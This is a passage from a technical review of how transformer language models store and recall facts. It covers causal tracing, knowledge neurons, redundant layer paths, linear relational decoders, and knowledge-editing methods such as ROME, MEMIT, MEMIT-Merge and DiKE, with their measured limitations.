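Most of the evidence comes from blocking parts of the computation. When Geva and colleagues stopped the prompt's last token from attending to the subject in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the answer fell by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the other tokens in earlier layers lowered the probability by 35% to 45%, so information about the relation seems to reach the last token before information about the subject does. Turning off ten consecutive early MLPs removed about 88% of the subject-related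 words that they could read from the subject's vector, whereas turning off attention removed less than 30%.

To test the last step, the researchers applied the unembedding matrix to what each attention layer added at the end of the prompt. In 68.2% of GPT2-XL's prompts, the top token from at least one attention layer was the final answer, compared with 31.3% for MLP layers. The account therefore fits most prompts but leaves a sizeable minority unexplained.

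Geva and colleagues also give attention a larger role in storing facts. Each attention layer has several heads that move information in parallel, each with its own weights. In 30.2% of the extractions in GPT2-XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, they found a head whose weights linked the subject's token to the answer. In GPT2-XL these links were spread over 150 heads, some of which had hundreds. ROME and MEMIT do not change the weights of attention heads.

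Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) looked more closely at extraction in *Summing Up the Facts*, mainly in Pythia-2.8B, a model with 2.8 billion parameters. Because the residual stream is a sum, they could calculate how much each head or MLP directly adds to the score of each possible answer. For "The Colosseum is in the country of", they found four kinds of contribution:

- **Subject heads** raise words connected with the Colosseum, such as "Italy" and "Rome".
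- **Relation heads** raise many countries, including "Italy" and "Spain", whatever the subject is.
- **Mixed heads** do both.
- **MLPs** at the last token raise countries in general.

The model outputs "Italy" because all of these contributions support it, though most would not be enough alone. Chughtai and colleagues compare this to testing whether a number is divisible by six. One circuit adds 1 if the number is even, another adds 1 if it is divisible by three, and a constant subtracts 1.5. The total is positive for 12 (0.5) and negative for 8 (−0.5), although neither circuit tests for divisibility by six itself.

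The subject heads respond even when their information is irrelevant. For example, one still promotes "basketball" after the prompt "Michael Jordan is from the country of". So a model can produce the right object for a triple without any component that holds the triple. However, the dataset was small and hand-written, and Chughtai and colleagues counted a prompt as correct if the answer was among the model's top ten predicted tokens. They also saw preliminary signs that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models.

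### Whether tracing shows where to edit

If causal tracing finds the place where a model stores a fact, editing should work best there. Hase and colleagues tested this on 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J knew. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect at various layers and separately edited those layers with ROME. They scored each edit by how much it raised the new object's probability, as a fraction of the maximum possible increase.

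The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. Many facts traced to layers outside the range that ROME and MEMIT usually edit, such as layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, yet edits within the usual range still worked.

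One reason to be cautious about the correlation is that ROME succeeded at nearly every layer, which left little variation for tracing to explain. Its average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. But Hase and colleagues got similar results with other editing methods and with scores for paraphrases and neighbouring subjects. They also tried different tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening one already in the model. Across these tasks and methods, layer choice explained 58.5% of the variance on average, which left more for tracing to explain, but tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

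Tracing did best on a task that copied its design, in which the edit had to make the model give the correct answer despite noise on the subject. Even there, always editing an early-to-middle layer would have worked better than using the tracing results to choose one.

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information that builds up at others. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They admit that this is puzzling, because reordering a transformer's layers does great damage, so where information enters should matter. Their result shows that a successful edit is poor evidence that the old fact was stored at the edited layer, which removes one of the main arguments for local storage. It does not show that tracing is wrong about where activations carry the answer.

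### Grammar neurons and reworded questions

Niu and colleagues applied the same tools to grammar. They took 1,000 pairs of sentences such as "Carl cures those horses" and "Carl cures that horses", and searched for knowledge neurons in BERT, an older model that fills in blanks. They found the same neuron for every noun paired with "these" or "those". They found another neuron for 93% of the nouns paired with "this" and 75% of those paired with "that".

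Switching off the plural neuron made "these" and "those" less likely, along with other plural words, such as "several", that had not been used to find the neuron. It also made "scattered" less likely, which is not a plural word but often appears before plural nouns, so the neuron seems to reflect which words occur together as well as grammatical number. But switching off the neurons that Niu and colleagues found changed BERT's choice between the right and wrong word in at most 5.2% of cases. Facts are not much easier to control this way. In earlier tests that Niu and colleagues cite, edits to knowledge neurons succeeded between 1.7% and 47.9% of the time.

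Causal tracing showed distinct early MLP and late attention sites for the Space Needle prompt, but not for grammar. Niu and colleagues also found many factual prompts for which the two sites weren't distinct.

They conclude that MLPs store patterns of word use and not knowledge. Whether that is right depends on what counts as knowledge, which the experiments can't settle. For someone editing a model, the more useful finding is that a few high-scoring neurons don't show that an item is stored separately. The plural neuron is used in a huge number of sentences. If the neurons for Canada's capital are used as widely, changing them will affect much more than that fact.

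ROME edits were also tied to particular words. After Niu and colleagues edited GPT2-XL to complete "To treat my toothache, I should see a" with "lawyer", the model still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". In a larger test, they edited the models' facts about people's fields of work and then asked for those people's occupations. If a person's field was changed to linguistics, for example, the model should call them a linguist. The edit carried over to the occupation in 52% of cases in GPT2-XL and 58% in LLaMA-2 7B.

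Even a change to the words around the subject can lead to different neurons, as Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) found in *Knowledge Localization*. They located the neurons for several wordings of each fact and calculated

$$\text{consistency} = \frac{\text{number of neurons found for at least two wordings}}{\text{number of neurons found for any wording}}.$$

Suppose three wordings lead to neurons {A, B, C}, {C, D} and {E, F}. Only C appears twice, so the consistency is 1/6, or about 0.17. A fact with its own fixed set of neurons would score close to 1.

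Chen and colleagues set a threshold to divide facts into consistent and inconsistent ones, and repeated the analysis with three methods of locating neurons. In LLaMA3-8B, 77% of facts were inconsistent under all three methods, compared with 55% in LLaMA2-7B and 42% in GPT-2. The percentages depend on the threshold, but the consistency scores themselves are very low. With Dai and colleagues' method, the inconsistent facts in LLaMA3-8B had an average score of 0.03, and even the "consistent" ones averaged only 0.16.

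Low scores could just mean that the locating methods are noisy, so Chen and colleagues also tried erasing facts by setting the weights of the located neurons to zero. The table gives their results for LLaMA3-8B. The first three scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text.

| Facts | Neurons erased | Wording used | Other wordings | Unrelated questions | Rise in perplexity |
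|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | Those for one wording | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 4% |
| Inconsistent | Those for one wording | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 5% |
| Consistent | Those for all wordings | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 18% |
| Inconsistent | Those for all wordings | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 105% |

For inconsistent facts, erasing the neurons for one wording had almost no effect on the others. Erasing the neurons for every wording did affect answers across wordings, but it also damaged unrelated answers and doubled the model's perplexity. Noise alone would not easily explain the difference between the two groups of facts. Chen and colleagues propose that neurons are tied to queries rather than to facts, and that attention selects the relevant ones for each query. The low scores in the first column also suggest that even the right neurons for a given wording usually hold only part of what produces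 the answer.

### Editing through the subject or the relation

A triple is a single item in a knowledge graph, so it should make no difference whether an editor reaches it through its subject or its relation. Wei, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Does Knowledge Localization Hold True?* by editing GPT2-XL and GPT-J from each side and then scoring the edits from both. These are their results for ROME on GPT-J:

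| Edit made through | Score on the entity side | Score on the relation side |
|---|---|---|
| The entity | 99.99% | 91.37% |
| The relation | 30.95% | 100% |

They also ran causal tracing with the noise on the relation's words instead of the subject's. The strongest effects moved to higher MLP layers and to attention in the middle and upper layers.

The evidence doesn't establish Wei and colleagues' inference that models store entities and relations separately, because Hase and colleagues' results mean that an edit's success doesn't reveal where the information was before. Wei and colleagues also explain only briefly how the two scores differ. A simpler explanation is that a ROME edit takes effect only where the model produces a key similar to the edited one, and a relation's words produce different keys from a subject's name. Under either explanation, editing one part of the triple did not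 reliably change the whole.

The roles of MLPs and attention in storing and recalling facts may also vary between model families. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that early MLPs play a key role in GPT-type models, whereas in Qwen-type models factual associations are concentrated more in attention.

### Several routes to the same answer

*Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) gives the most detailed evidence on which layers a model needs to recall a fact. For both LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, the researchers chose 2,000 CounterFact prompts that the model completed correctly with a single token. They then looked for the smallest set of layers that had to process the subject's name for the model to still answer correctly.

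Their first operation, *lock*, finds where this processing can stop. It copies the subject's vectors from one layer into all higher layers, which keeps them fixed while the rest of the prompt runs normally. The path ends at the earliest layer where the model still gives the right answer after this copying. On average, this was layer 4.61 of 32 in LLaMA and layer 7.97 of 36 in Qwen.

A second operation, *isolate*, tests which of the earlier layers are necessary. For the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", the researchers choose a few layers and pass Merkel's vectors directly from one to the next. In the layers they skip, they insert vectors from the same prompt about Bill Gates, so any information the model uses from those layers favors "English". If the model still answers "German", it did not need the skipped layers. The search starts at the embedding, the vector for each token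 before any layer has processed it, and always makes the longest jump that preserves the correct answer. For Merkel, a jump to layer 5 failed but a jump to layer 4 succeeded, and the next jump led to layer 8.

To look for an alternative path, Hochman and colleagues repeated the search without requiring it to end at the layer found by locking.

| | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| **Primary path** | | |
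| Mean length | 5.91 | 7.97 |
| Mean final layer | 4.61 | 7.97 |
| Paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Mean number of layers skipped | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| **Alternative path** | | |
| Prompts with a different path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Mean length | 9.47 | 10.47 |
| Mean final layer | 13.93 | 18.06 |

Lengths include the embedding, and layer numbers start at zero, so the two figures of 7.97 for Qwen measure different things and match by coincidence.

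Recalling a fact usually requires several layers in both models. In LLaMA, two thirds of the primary paths are unbroken runs of early layers, so the "non-contiguous" in the title describes Qwen much better. The alternative paths are longer and deeper than the primary ones in both models. Joining the start of the primary path to the end of the alternative one made another working path for 35.4% of prompts in LLaMA and 32.8% in Qwen.

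Hochman and colleagues also tested whether the vector at the end of a path is necessary and sufficient for the correct answer. Replacing it and all later vectors with those of the other person made the answer wrong in over 99% of primary paths, so it is necessary. But when they kept that vector and replaced all the earlier ones, the answer was still wrong in 44.5% of cases in LLaMA and 56.1% in Qwen. In those cases, later tokens must also have taken information from the subject at earlier layers. This is hard to reconcile with a single look-up that retrieves the fact at one point.

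The inserted vectors could have shaped the paths, so the researchers ran a version of the experiment without them. The primary paths barely changed. The alternative paths stayed about the same length but ended several layers deeper, at layer 17.73 in LLaMA and 20.87 in Qwen, so their exact position depends on the method used to find them.

Hochman and colleagues conclude that models store facts across several layers, but their experiments show only that several layers must process the name. By their own description, a layer on the path might extract part of the fact, prepare the vector for a later layer, or convert the result into a usable form. Only the first is storage. They also treat each layer as a whole, so their results don't separate the contribution of attention from that of the MLP. The distinction between storing and preparing may explain Hase and colleagues' puzzle. Hochman and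 colleagues suggest that an edit works when it changes a stage the computation has to pass through, even if the fact itself comes from elsewhere.

They searched for only two paths per prompt and did not try every combination of layers, so there may be many more. But they do not know whether the model uses the alternative paths in a normal run. These paths could be leftovers from training that work only when someone forces information through them. If so, they would matter little for ordinary answers, but the old fact might still be recoverable through one of them after an edit.

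### Diffusion language models

The models discussed so far are autoregressive, meaning they write from left to right and each token can draw only on those before it. A masked diffusion language model instead fills in hidden tokens anywhere in a text, and every token can attend to every other. In *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, Guo, Mao and Guo (2026) adapted causal tracing to two such models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, by hiding the subject instead of adding noise to it.

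Guo and colleagues found that restoring the first nine layers of LLaDA-8B at the subject's tokens recovered 93.6% of the lost probability. This is consistent with earlier work by Park and Jo (2026), who found that edits to diffusion models work best in an early-to-middle MLP at the subject's last token. Yet no single MLP layer in LLaDA-8B accounted for more than about 3%. A second peak appeared at layers 18 to 25, but these layers were passing on information from the early ones. When Guo and colleagues restored the early layers and blocked the later ones, the recovery fell from 94.6% to 1.9%.

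But the early MLPs receive different information. Attention in the first layer alone recovered 23.8% of the lost probability, more than any other single component. When Guo and colleagues let the subject's tokens attend only to the relation's words in that layer, 84% of this effect remained. So, unlike in a GPT model, the vector for "Elon Musk" already contains something about "was born in" by the time the MLPs process it.

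The key in a diffusion model therefore depends on both the subject and the wording of the relation, which makes an edit more likely to miss a paraphrase. On CounterFact, an edit to LLaDA-8B based on one wording carried over to 53.7% of paraphrases. When Guo and colleagues calculated the edit from several versions of the sentence, with parts of the relation hidden, it carried over to 67.9%. The same change raised the rate in Dream-7B from 72.1% to 99.2%.

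Even in LLaDA-8B, reversed questions needed a separate edit. Editing only the forward direction left accuracy on them almost unchanged, at 22.5%. Editing both directions, again from several versions of the sentence, raised it to 63.2%. The architecture lets the model look up a fact from either end, but doesn't make both look-ups use the same stored item.

### What redundancy rules out

These results are strong evidence against the simplest form of separate storage, in which each fact has its own layer or fixed set of neurons, and none of the experiments supports it. Recall involves several layers, attention as well as MLPs, and components that serve many facts. Most of the experiments used models with eight billion parameters or fewer, so the details may differ in the largest current models.

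Redundancy does not determine whether an editor can change one fact alone. A model could split the two-weight memory with weights (3, 1) into two copies, each with weights (1.5, 0.5), and add their outputs. The first question, with key (1, 1), still gets the answer 2 + 2 = 4. To change this to 6, an editor can add 1 to each weight in the first copy and ignore the second. As with a single copy, the answer for (1, −1) stays at 2 and the answer for (1, 0) rises from 3 to 4. Storing everything twice does not change the interference, because interference depends on how the keys overlap in the copy that the editor changes.

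Redundancy makes it harder to remove a fact, because an editor has to find every copy. Changing the model's answer only requires the new answer to outweigh the old one.

These experiments compare layers, heads and neurons, but ROME and MEMIT write along directions that span thousands of neurons. Two facts could use the same layers and many of the same neurons and still lie in directions that barely overlap.

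## How facts about one subject share a representation

Facts about the same subject are the hardest to change separately. When a model answers what instrument Miles Davis played or where he was born, it uses the vector at the last token of his name. To change one answer and keep the other, an editor has to alter only part of the information in that vector.

### Reading one attribute from the subject's vector

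By the middle layers of a model, the vector at "Davis" carries information about the trumpet, Miles Davis's birthplace of Alton, Illinois, and much else. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, investigated how a model selects one of these attributes when it reads words such as "plays the". They suspected that, for a given relation, the rest of the model approximately multiplies the subject's vector by a single matrix and adds a constant.

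Let $s$ be the subject's vector at a middle layer, and let $o$ be the vector at the end of the prompt after the last layer, from which the model predicts the next token. With the relation fixed, the model computes $o$ from $s$ by some complicated function $F$. Near any one subject $s_0$, a straight-line approximation to this function is

$$F(s) \approx F(s_0) + W(s - s_0),$$

where $W$ is the matrix of derivatives of $F$ at $s_0$. Hernandez and colleagues averaged the matrix and the constant over eight example subjects, which gave them one decoder for the whole relation:

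$$\mathrm{LRE}(s) = \beta W s + b.$$

LRE stands for "linear relational embedding". The number $\beta$ is there because the averaged matrix underestimates how strongly $o$ responds to changes in $s$.

Hernandez and colleagues tested the decoder on subjects outside the eight examples, measuring how often its top token matched the full model's, a score they call faithfulness. They tested 47 relations, mainly in GPT-J. In 48% of these relations, the decoder matched the model for a majority of subjects. For the chief executives of companies, however, no linear method scored above 6%, although GPT-J itself named the right person for 69 companies. The decoder tended to do worst on relations whose answers are names of people or companies, perhaps because there are too many possible answers for a single layer to encode linearly.

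To check that the model uses this information, Hernandez and colleagues ran the decoder backwards. If $o'$ is the final vector for Cat Stevens, who played the guitar, then adding

$$\Delta s = W^{-1}(o' - o)$$

to Davis's vector should make the model say that Davis plays the guitar. For nearly all relations, such changes succeeded more often than the decoder had predicted the model's answer in the first place. This is good evidence that the direction matters to the model. But a change counted as a success if the new object became the top prediction, whatever happened to Davis's birthplace.

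The decoders can also recover a fact that the model doesn't state. Hernandez and colleagues wrote prompts that repeated a falsehood, such as "The capital city of England is Oslo", and then asked GPT-J to complete the same sentence. It gave the true answer in only 2% of 11,891 such prompts. The relation's decoder, applied to the subject's vector, ranked the true answer first in 54%. An observer can therefore often read a fact from the activations whether or not the model is about to state it, which is what the weaker form of separate readout requires.

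### Relations or broader properties

*The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues, 2025) applied the decoder for each relation to the subjects of every other relation. Most decoders worked best on their own relation, but several reached a faithfulness above 0.7 on a different one. If the model kept a separate slot in the subject's vector for each relation, a decoder for one relation should be useless for the others. The relations that share decoders usually concern the same broad property. For example, the country a capital belongs to and the country a dish comes from are both "the country of X".

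This overlap makes the decoders very compressible. For GPT-J, 47 separate matrices contain about 788 million numbers. Christ and colleagues trained a shared structure with fewer than one million, and it was more faithful than decoders fitted one relation at a time. They conclude that the decoders extract coarse properties rather than distinct relations.

Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, found similar sharing between two relations that have different answers. They tested 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city, such as Australia (Canberra and Sydney). Each decoder has two parts, a constant $b$ and a subject term $\beta W s$. The researchers combined the constant from the decoder for capitals with the subject term from the decoder for largest cities. The combination produced the right capital for 12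 countries, the same number as the ordinary decoder for capitals, while the constant alone produced none.

A simple explanation is that the subject term raises the scores of many words connected with Australia, including both cities, while the constant raises the scores of capitals in general. Only Canberra gets a higher score from both. This fits Chughtai and colleagues' account, in which some attention heads promote words connected with the subject and others promote words that suit the relation. The sample is small, and even the ordinary decoder failed on ten of the countries. Where this explanation holds, the subject's vector only needs to favour words connected with the country, without a separate slot for its capital, because the relation favours capitals.

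The same study helps explain why some facts are much easier to read out than others. In OLMo-3-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, decoders matched the model on 87.5% of capitals but only 7.5% of people's fathers. Rohweder and colleagues built another decoder from the neutral prompt "{} is known for", which mentions no relation. Across 28 relations, the higher this decoder ranked the model's answers, the more faithful the ordinary decoders tended to be, with a correlation of 0.74. In six other models, the correlation was between 0.43 and 0.69. A fact seems to be easy to read out largely because it is prominent in the subject's vector, with the relation itself mattering less. *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (2026) reports that the wording of the question can matter too.

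### One key for many facts

When ROME and MEMIT write several facts about one subject, the edits can conflict. Both methods compute the same key for "John Smith plays basketball" and "John Smith comes from England", because the words after a name don't affect its key. The two edits require different values, but a matrix returns only one value for each key.

Suppose that values have just two numbers, and that the editor's search has found (1, 0) for basketball and (0, 1) for England. Whatever matrix the editor chooses, it will return some single value $(a, b)$ for the shared key. Least squares chooses $a$ and $b$ to minimise

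$$(a-1)^2 + b^2 + a^2 + (b-1)^2.$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $a$ to zero gives $2(a-1) + 2a = 0$, so $a = 0.5$, and likewise $b = 0.5$. The matrix returns (0.5, 0.5), which contains each new fact at half strength. With 100 edits of this kind, each fact would have a hundredth of its full strength. MEMIT also protects old associations, which weakens the new ones further.

With ROME, the matrix returns (1, 0) after the first edit and (0, 1) after the second, so nothing remains of the first. Both edits use the same key, and a key's overlap $p$ with itself in the editing formula is 1, so the second edit moves the first fact's value by the full gap. With real vectors, the second search might find a value that still supports the first fact, but its objective has no term that rewards this.

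Dong, Shen and Xia (2025), in *MEMIT-Merge*, measured how much the collision reduces editing success. They took 100 relations from Wikidata, each with an object, and assigned them all to "John Smith". For comparison, they assigned the same relations and objects to 100 different people. On Llama-3-8B, MEMIT wrote 99% of the facts about different people successfully but only 38% of those about John Smith. The decline began with two edits in a batch.

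Even 38% may overstate how well the method works. Several of the weakest results in these experiments are close to 23%, including some where the editor left almost every other answer unchanged, so a score near 23% may mean that the editor did very little.

Dong and colleagues also varied how similar the keys were. The sentence "John Smith's father is" puts the relation after the name, so all the keys are identical. In "The name of the father of John Smith is", the relation comes first and can influence the vector at "Smith". In Qwen2.5-1.5B, this raised the average distance between keys from zero to 10.5, compared with about 26 for different people. The closer the keys were, the more edits failed. The failures are therefore unlikely to come from something else about John Smith, such as the implausibility of 100 invented facts about one man.

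Ordinary benchmarks had hidden the problem because they rarely edit the same subject twice. CounterFact averages 1.1 records per subject. *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (Duan, Duan and colleagues, 2025) introduced S²RKE, a benchmark with 22,064 edits to 4,503 subjects, or 4.9 per subject. One set of edits moves the film *Double Xposure* from China to a Polish county, changes its date from 2012 to 1910, and makes it 15 minutes longer.

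Duan and colleagues tested whether later edits undo earlier ones by making a series of edits in which the first and last concerned either the same subject or different subjects. With ROME, MEMIT and PMET (a variant of MEMIT), the first edit scored much lower when the last one shared its subject. In a separate test with MEMIT on GPT-J, the keys for two facts about one subject had a cosine similarity close to 1, so they pointed in almost the same direction.

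### Fitting several facts into one value

The collision arises because the editor searches for each value separately. In the two-number example, the target for basketball is (1, 0), but the zero is unnecessary if the model uses only the first number to answer questions about sport. The value (1, 1) would work for both questions. Averaging the separate targets doesn't produce this value, but searching for one value that satisfies both facts can.

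Dong and colleagues' method, MEMIT-Merge, does such a search. It groups the edits by subject and looks for a single value $v$ that minimises the sum

$$\sum_{j} -\log P_v\left[o_j \mid s, r_j\right],$$

where $r_j$ and $o_j$ are the relation and new object of the $j$-th edit to subject $s$. Everything else works as in MEMIT. The table gives the success rates for 100 edits, with ordinary fine-tuning for comparison.

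| Model | MEMIT, different people | MEMIT, John Smith | MEMIT-Merge, John Smith | Fine-tuning, different people | Fine-tuning, John Smith |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 100% | 27% | 51% | 47% | 52% |
| Llama-3-8B | 99% | 38% | 71% | 73% | 67% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100% | 30% | 55% | 23% | 26% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99% | 31% | 67% | 23% | 28% |

Fine-tuning shows no comparable drop when the edits share a subject. In the Qwen models this means little, because fine-tuning hardly worked for anyone. The same caution applies to Duan and colleagues' tests, in which the editors that suffered least from shared subjects were also less effective overall. But on Llama-3-8B, fine-tuning wrote 67% of the facts about John Smith, far more than MEMIT. The model can evidently give many new answers about one person, so the collision belongs to the editing method. (Fine-tuning pays for this with heavy damage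 elsewhere. Only about a quarter of the unrelated answers survived on Llama-3-8B.)

The identical keys in this collision come from the model, not the editor. When a name comes before its relation, the model has just one vector at the name's last token, and that vector cannot depend on the question that follows. Whatever the MLPs add there must therefore serve every later question about the person. They cannot be looking up a single triple at that point, and what they retrieve is closer to a profile of the entity.

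The success of merging suggests that such a profile can hold many attributes that later layers can read separately. A single value produced 71 of 100 new answers, which would have been impossible if every change for one relation spoiled the others. But the merged facts are less robust. On reworded prompts, MEMIT-Merge's success rate on Llama-3-8B fell to 44%, whereas MEMIT's edits to different people still worked in 91% of cases.

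Liu, Si and colleagues (2026) studied this fragility in *Beyond the Covariance Trap*, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 200 samples from S²RKE. They measured how much random noise they could add to an inserted value before the model lost the new answers. A value for a single fact tolerated noise of length 92.9 on average, while a merged value tolerated only 23.3. Rewording the edited sentence as a question or an instruction changed the key slightly, and the edited matrix turned that change into an average shift of 26.1 in the value, slightly more than a merged value could tolerate. This would explain why models repeated merged facts in the original wording but failed when a user asked for them.

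Part of the shift comes from the matrix $C$ in the editing formula, because multiplying by $C^{-1}$ amplifies small differences between keys in rarely used directions. When Liu and colleagues replaced $C$ with the identity matrix, the average shift fell to 17.4, which is within the tolerance.

They also compared the directions in which different relations pushed the shared value during the search. For two relations of one subject, these gradients were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of 0.04 to 0.08. This is weak evidence about how the relations interact, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly perpendicular. Liu and colleagues describe this as a conflict, since one value has to meet many unrelated requirements. The result could also be favourable for editing, since a small step that improves one relation would barely affect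 the other.

*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) still lists editing several relations of one subject among the open challenges for locate-then-edit methods, particularly in long texts.

### What happens to the subject's other facts

Most editors change only one fact about a subject and are supposed to leave the others as they were. Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark called FINE-KED to check this. Each of its 3,085 edits is paired with another fact about the same subject that has a different relation and object. For example, an edit might change Mitch McConnell's father, and the test then asks for McConnell's country of citizenship. A language model sorted the pairs by how similar the two relations are, from easy pairs, such as a person's child and the awards they have won, to hard ones, such as a country's head of state and its capital.

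The scoring is stricter than CounterFact's, because the right object has to be the model's top prediction. These are the results for same-subject facts on LLaMA-3 8B:

| Editor | Easy | Middle | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.1% | 80.3% | 81.3% | 80.9% |
| Fine-tuning | 69.4% | 63.0% | 49.6% | 62.8% |
| MEND | 71.5% | 63.4% | 54.7% | 65.2% |
| ROME | 56.8% | 50.7% | 47.8% | 53.0% |
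| MEMIT | 64.6% | 54.9% | 62.6% | 61.5% |
| AlphaEdit | 68.1% | 59.2% | 67.8% | 65.6% |
| DiKE | 72.7% | 65.3% | 72.4% | 70.6% |

All these editors wrote at least 94% of the new facts. ROME lowered scores by 27.9 points here, compared with only 8.6 points on CounterFact's neighbouring subjects. The two benchmarks score answers differently, so these figures are only roughly comparable. But Zhang and colleagues also compared the two kinds of fact directly, testing one of each for 1,000 edits, and found that the edits damaged other facts about the same subject markedly more than facts about unrelated subjects.

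In the editing formula, ROME and AlphaEdit both protect other facts through their keys. A question about the same subject uses nearly the same key as the edit, so neither method can protect its answer this way, and any protection has to come from the value. In FINE-KED, the keys are similar rather than identical because most prompts put the relation before the name.

Fine-tuning also did badly, so the damage is not limited to methods that use keys. The pattern was different, though. Fine-tuning lost 12 points on easy pairs and 32 on hard ones, and on CounterFact it had ruined the answers about other subjects with the same relation. It seems to tie the new object to the relation, whereas ROME ties it to the subject. Neither method reliably isolates the combination of subject and relation that a triple specifies.

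Individual examples show two ways that editing one fact with ROME can damage other facts about the same subject. The new object can appear in another relation. After an edit that named "Angora" as Guinea's head of state, the model also gave Angora as the capital. An edit can also change another attribute to a value unrelated to the new object. After an edit that made CNN the employer of Sanjay Gupta, the model called Gupta a Roman Catholic instead of a Hindu.

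Not every changed answer is clearly a mistake. One edit changes the footballer Christian Atsu's birthplace to a parish in Stockholm, and the model passes the test only if it still says he is a citizen of Ghana. The two facts are logically independent, but a birthplace is evidence about citizenship, so someone who learned only the new birthplace might reasonably become less sure of his citizenship. The changed answers about Guinea and Gupta are harder to justify this way.

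### Splitting the vector before editing

Zhang and colleagues propose DiKE, a method that tries to protect the subject's other facts by splitting the subject's vector in two. One part should carry the fact to be edited, and the other everything else about the subject.

The split uses two vectors from the model. The first, $h_s$, is the subject's vector at its last token, and the second, $h_r$, comes from the last token of the prompt in a later layer and represents the relation. From these, DiKE calculates a related part $z_r$ and an unrelated part $z_u$:

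$$z_r = f(W_1 h_s + W_2 h_r), \qquad z_u = f(W_3 h_s + W_4 h_r).$$

Here $f$ is a fixed non-linear function. A further pair of matrices puts the parts back together, as $W_5 z_r + W_6 z_u$.

At the start, these matrices don't separate anything. Zhang and colleagues train them with three objectives:

- **Difference:** each part should resemble the original subject vector more than it resembles the other part.
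- **Content:** when $z_r$ replaces the subject's vector, the model should still answer the question about the fact to be edited. When $z_u$ replaces it, the model should still answer questions about the subject's other facts.
- **Completeness:** the two parts together should reproduce the original vector.

The training happens once for each model and uses 4,722 triples about 1,784 subjects. The matrices then stay fixed for all later edits.

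To make an edit, DiKE searches for a change to $z_r$ that leads the model to give the new object, and it leaves $z_u$ as it was. Recombining the parts gives the target for the subject's vector, and subtracting what the other components contribute gives the value $v$ that the MLP should return. The weight update then has to produce this value while changing $z_u$ as little as possible, both for the edited subject and for the sample of existing keys. If one ignores the function $f$, the solution is

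$$W' = W + (W_3^{\top}W_3 + I)^{-1}\,\Delta_{\mathrm{MEMIT}},$$

where $\Delta_{\mathrm{MEMIT}}$ is the update that MEMIT would make for the same key and value.

The extra factor multiplies the update on the left, so it acts on the values that the matrix returns, while $C^{-1}$ acts on the keys. If $W_3$ stretches one of its singular directions by a factor $a$, the extra factor multiplies the update's component in that direction by $1/(1 + a^2)$. The change goes through in full when $a = 0$, but only a fifth of it remains when $a = 2$. DiKE therefore suppresses changes in the directions that matter most for the subject's other facts.

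The result on LLaMA-3 8B, 70.6%, is the best in the table but still 10.3 points below the unedited model. Zhang and colleagues also got some of the improvement from a simpler change to MEMIT. Requiring the new value to preserve three other facts about the subject raised MEMIT's score from 61.5% to 66.3%. DiKE doesn't need a list of facts to preserve for each edit.

The split seems to generalise. Only 1.39% of the subjects in FINE-KED also appeared in the data used to train the split. On hard pairs where both the subject and the relation were new, DiKE preserved 72.2% of the other facts, slightly more than AlphaEdit's 69.3% and far more than ROME's 46.0%. With batches of up to eight edits to one subject, DiKE also wrote nearly all the new facts in most settings, while ROME's performance fell sharply.

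This is evidence that an editor can partly separate one fact about a subject from the rest, but weaker evidence that the model represents those facts separately. DiKE makes a new split for each relation, using matrices that researchers trained for this purpose, and each split only separates one fact from all the others together. A vector could allow many such splits without having natural parts.

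Park, Kim and Jo (2025), in *SUIT*, restrict the value more tightly. They allow an edit to move the subject's vector $h$ in only two directions, $w_1$ for the new object and $w_2$ for the old one, both found by gradient descent. The method then swaps the components of $h$ along these directions. If $h$ has a component of 1 along $w_1$ and 5 along $w_2$, and the directions are perpendicular, the edited vector has 5 along $w_1$ and 1 along $w_2$. They report strong editing performance with much less damage to other knowledge than AlphaEdit causes. These results can't be attributed to the two directions alone, because the method also removes from each key whatever many entities have in common. Their measure of damage uses prompts about neighbouring subjects, so it doesn't test whether an edit damages other facts about the same subject.

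### Looking for attributes that come apart

A failed edit may reflect a flaw in the editing method rather than how the model stores facts. A more direct way to test whether a model separates a subject's attributes is to look for parts of the subject's vector that each control one attribute. *RAVEL* (2024) introduced a benchmark for methods that attempt this. Suppose a method identifies one part of a city's vector as carrying its country. If that is correct, replacing that part of the vector for Paris with the corresponding part for Tokyo should make the model place Paris in Japan without changing its answers about Paris's other attributes.

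The benchmark compared five families of methods on Llama2-7B. The best was a version of Distributed Alignment Search, which learns a set of directions in the vector space instead of choosing among existing neurons. This version was trained jointly to change the chosen attribute and preserve the others. Some attributes were still more entangled than others, and they separated gradually over the layers. An edit at an early layer may therefore act on the subject's vector before its attributes have separated.

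Unlike Distributed Alignment Search, sparse autoencoders don't require researchers to specify which attribute to look for. Researchers train these networks to reconstruct each activation vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a much longer list. An autoencoder might separate features that overlap in superposition, and those features might be better candidates for units of knowledge than neurons.

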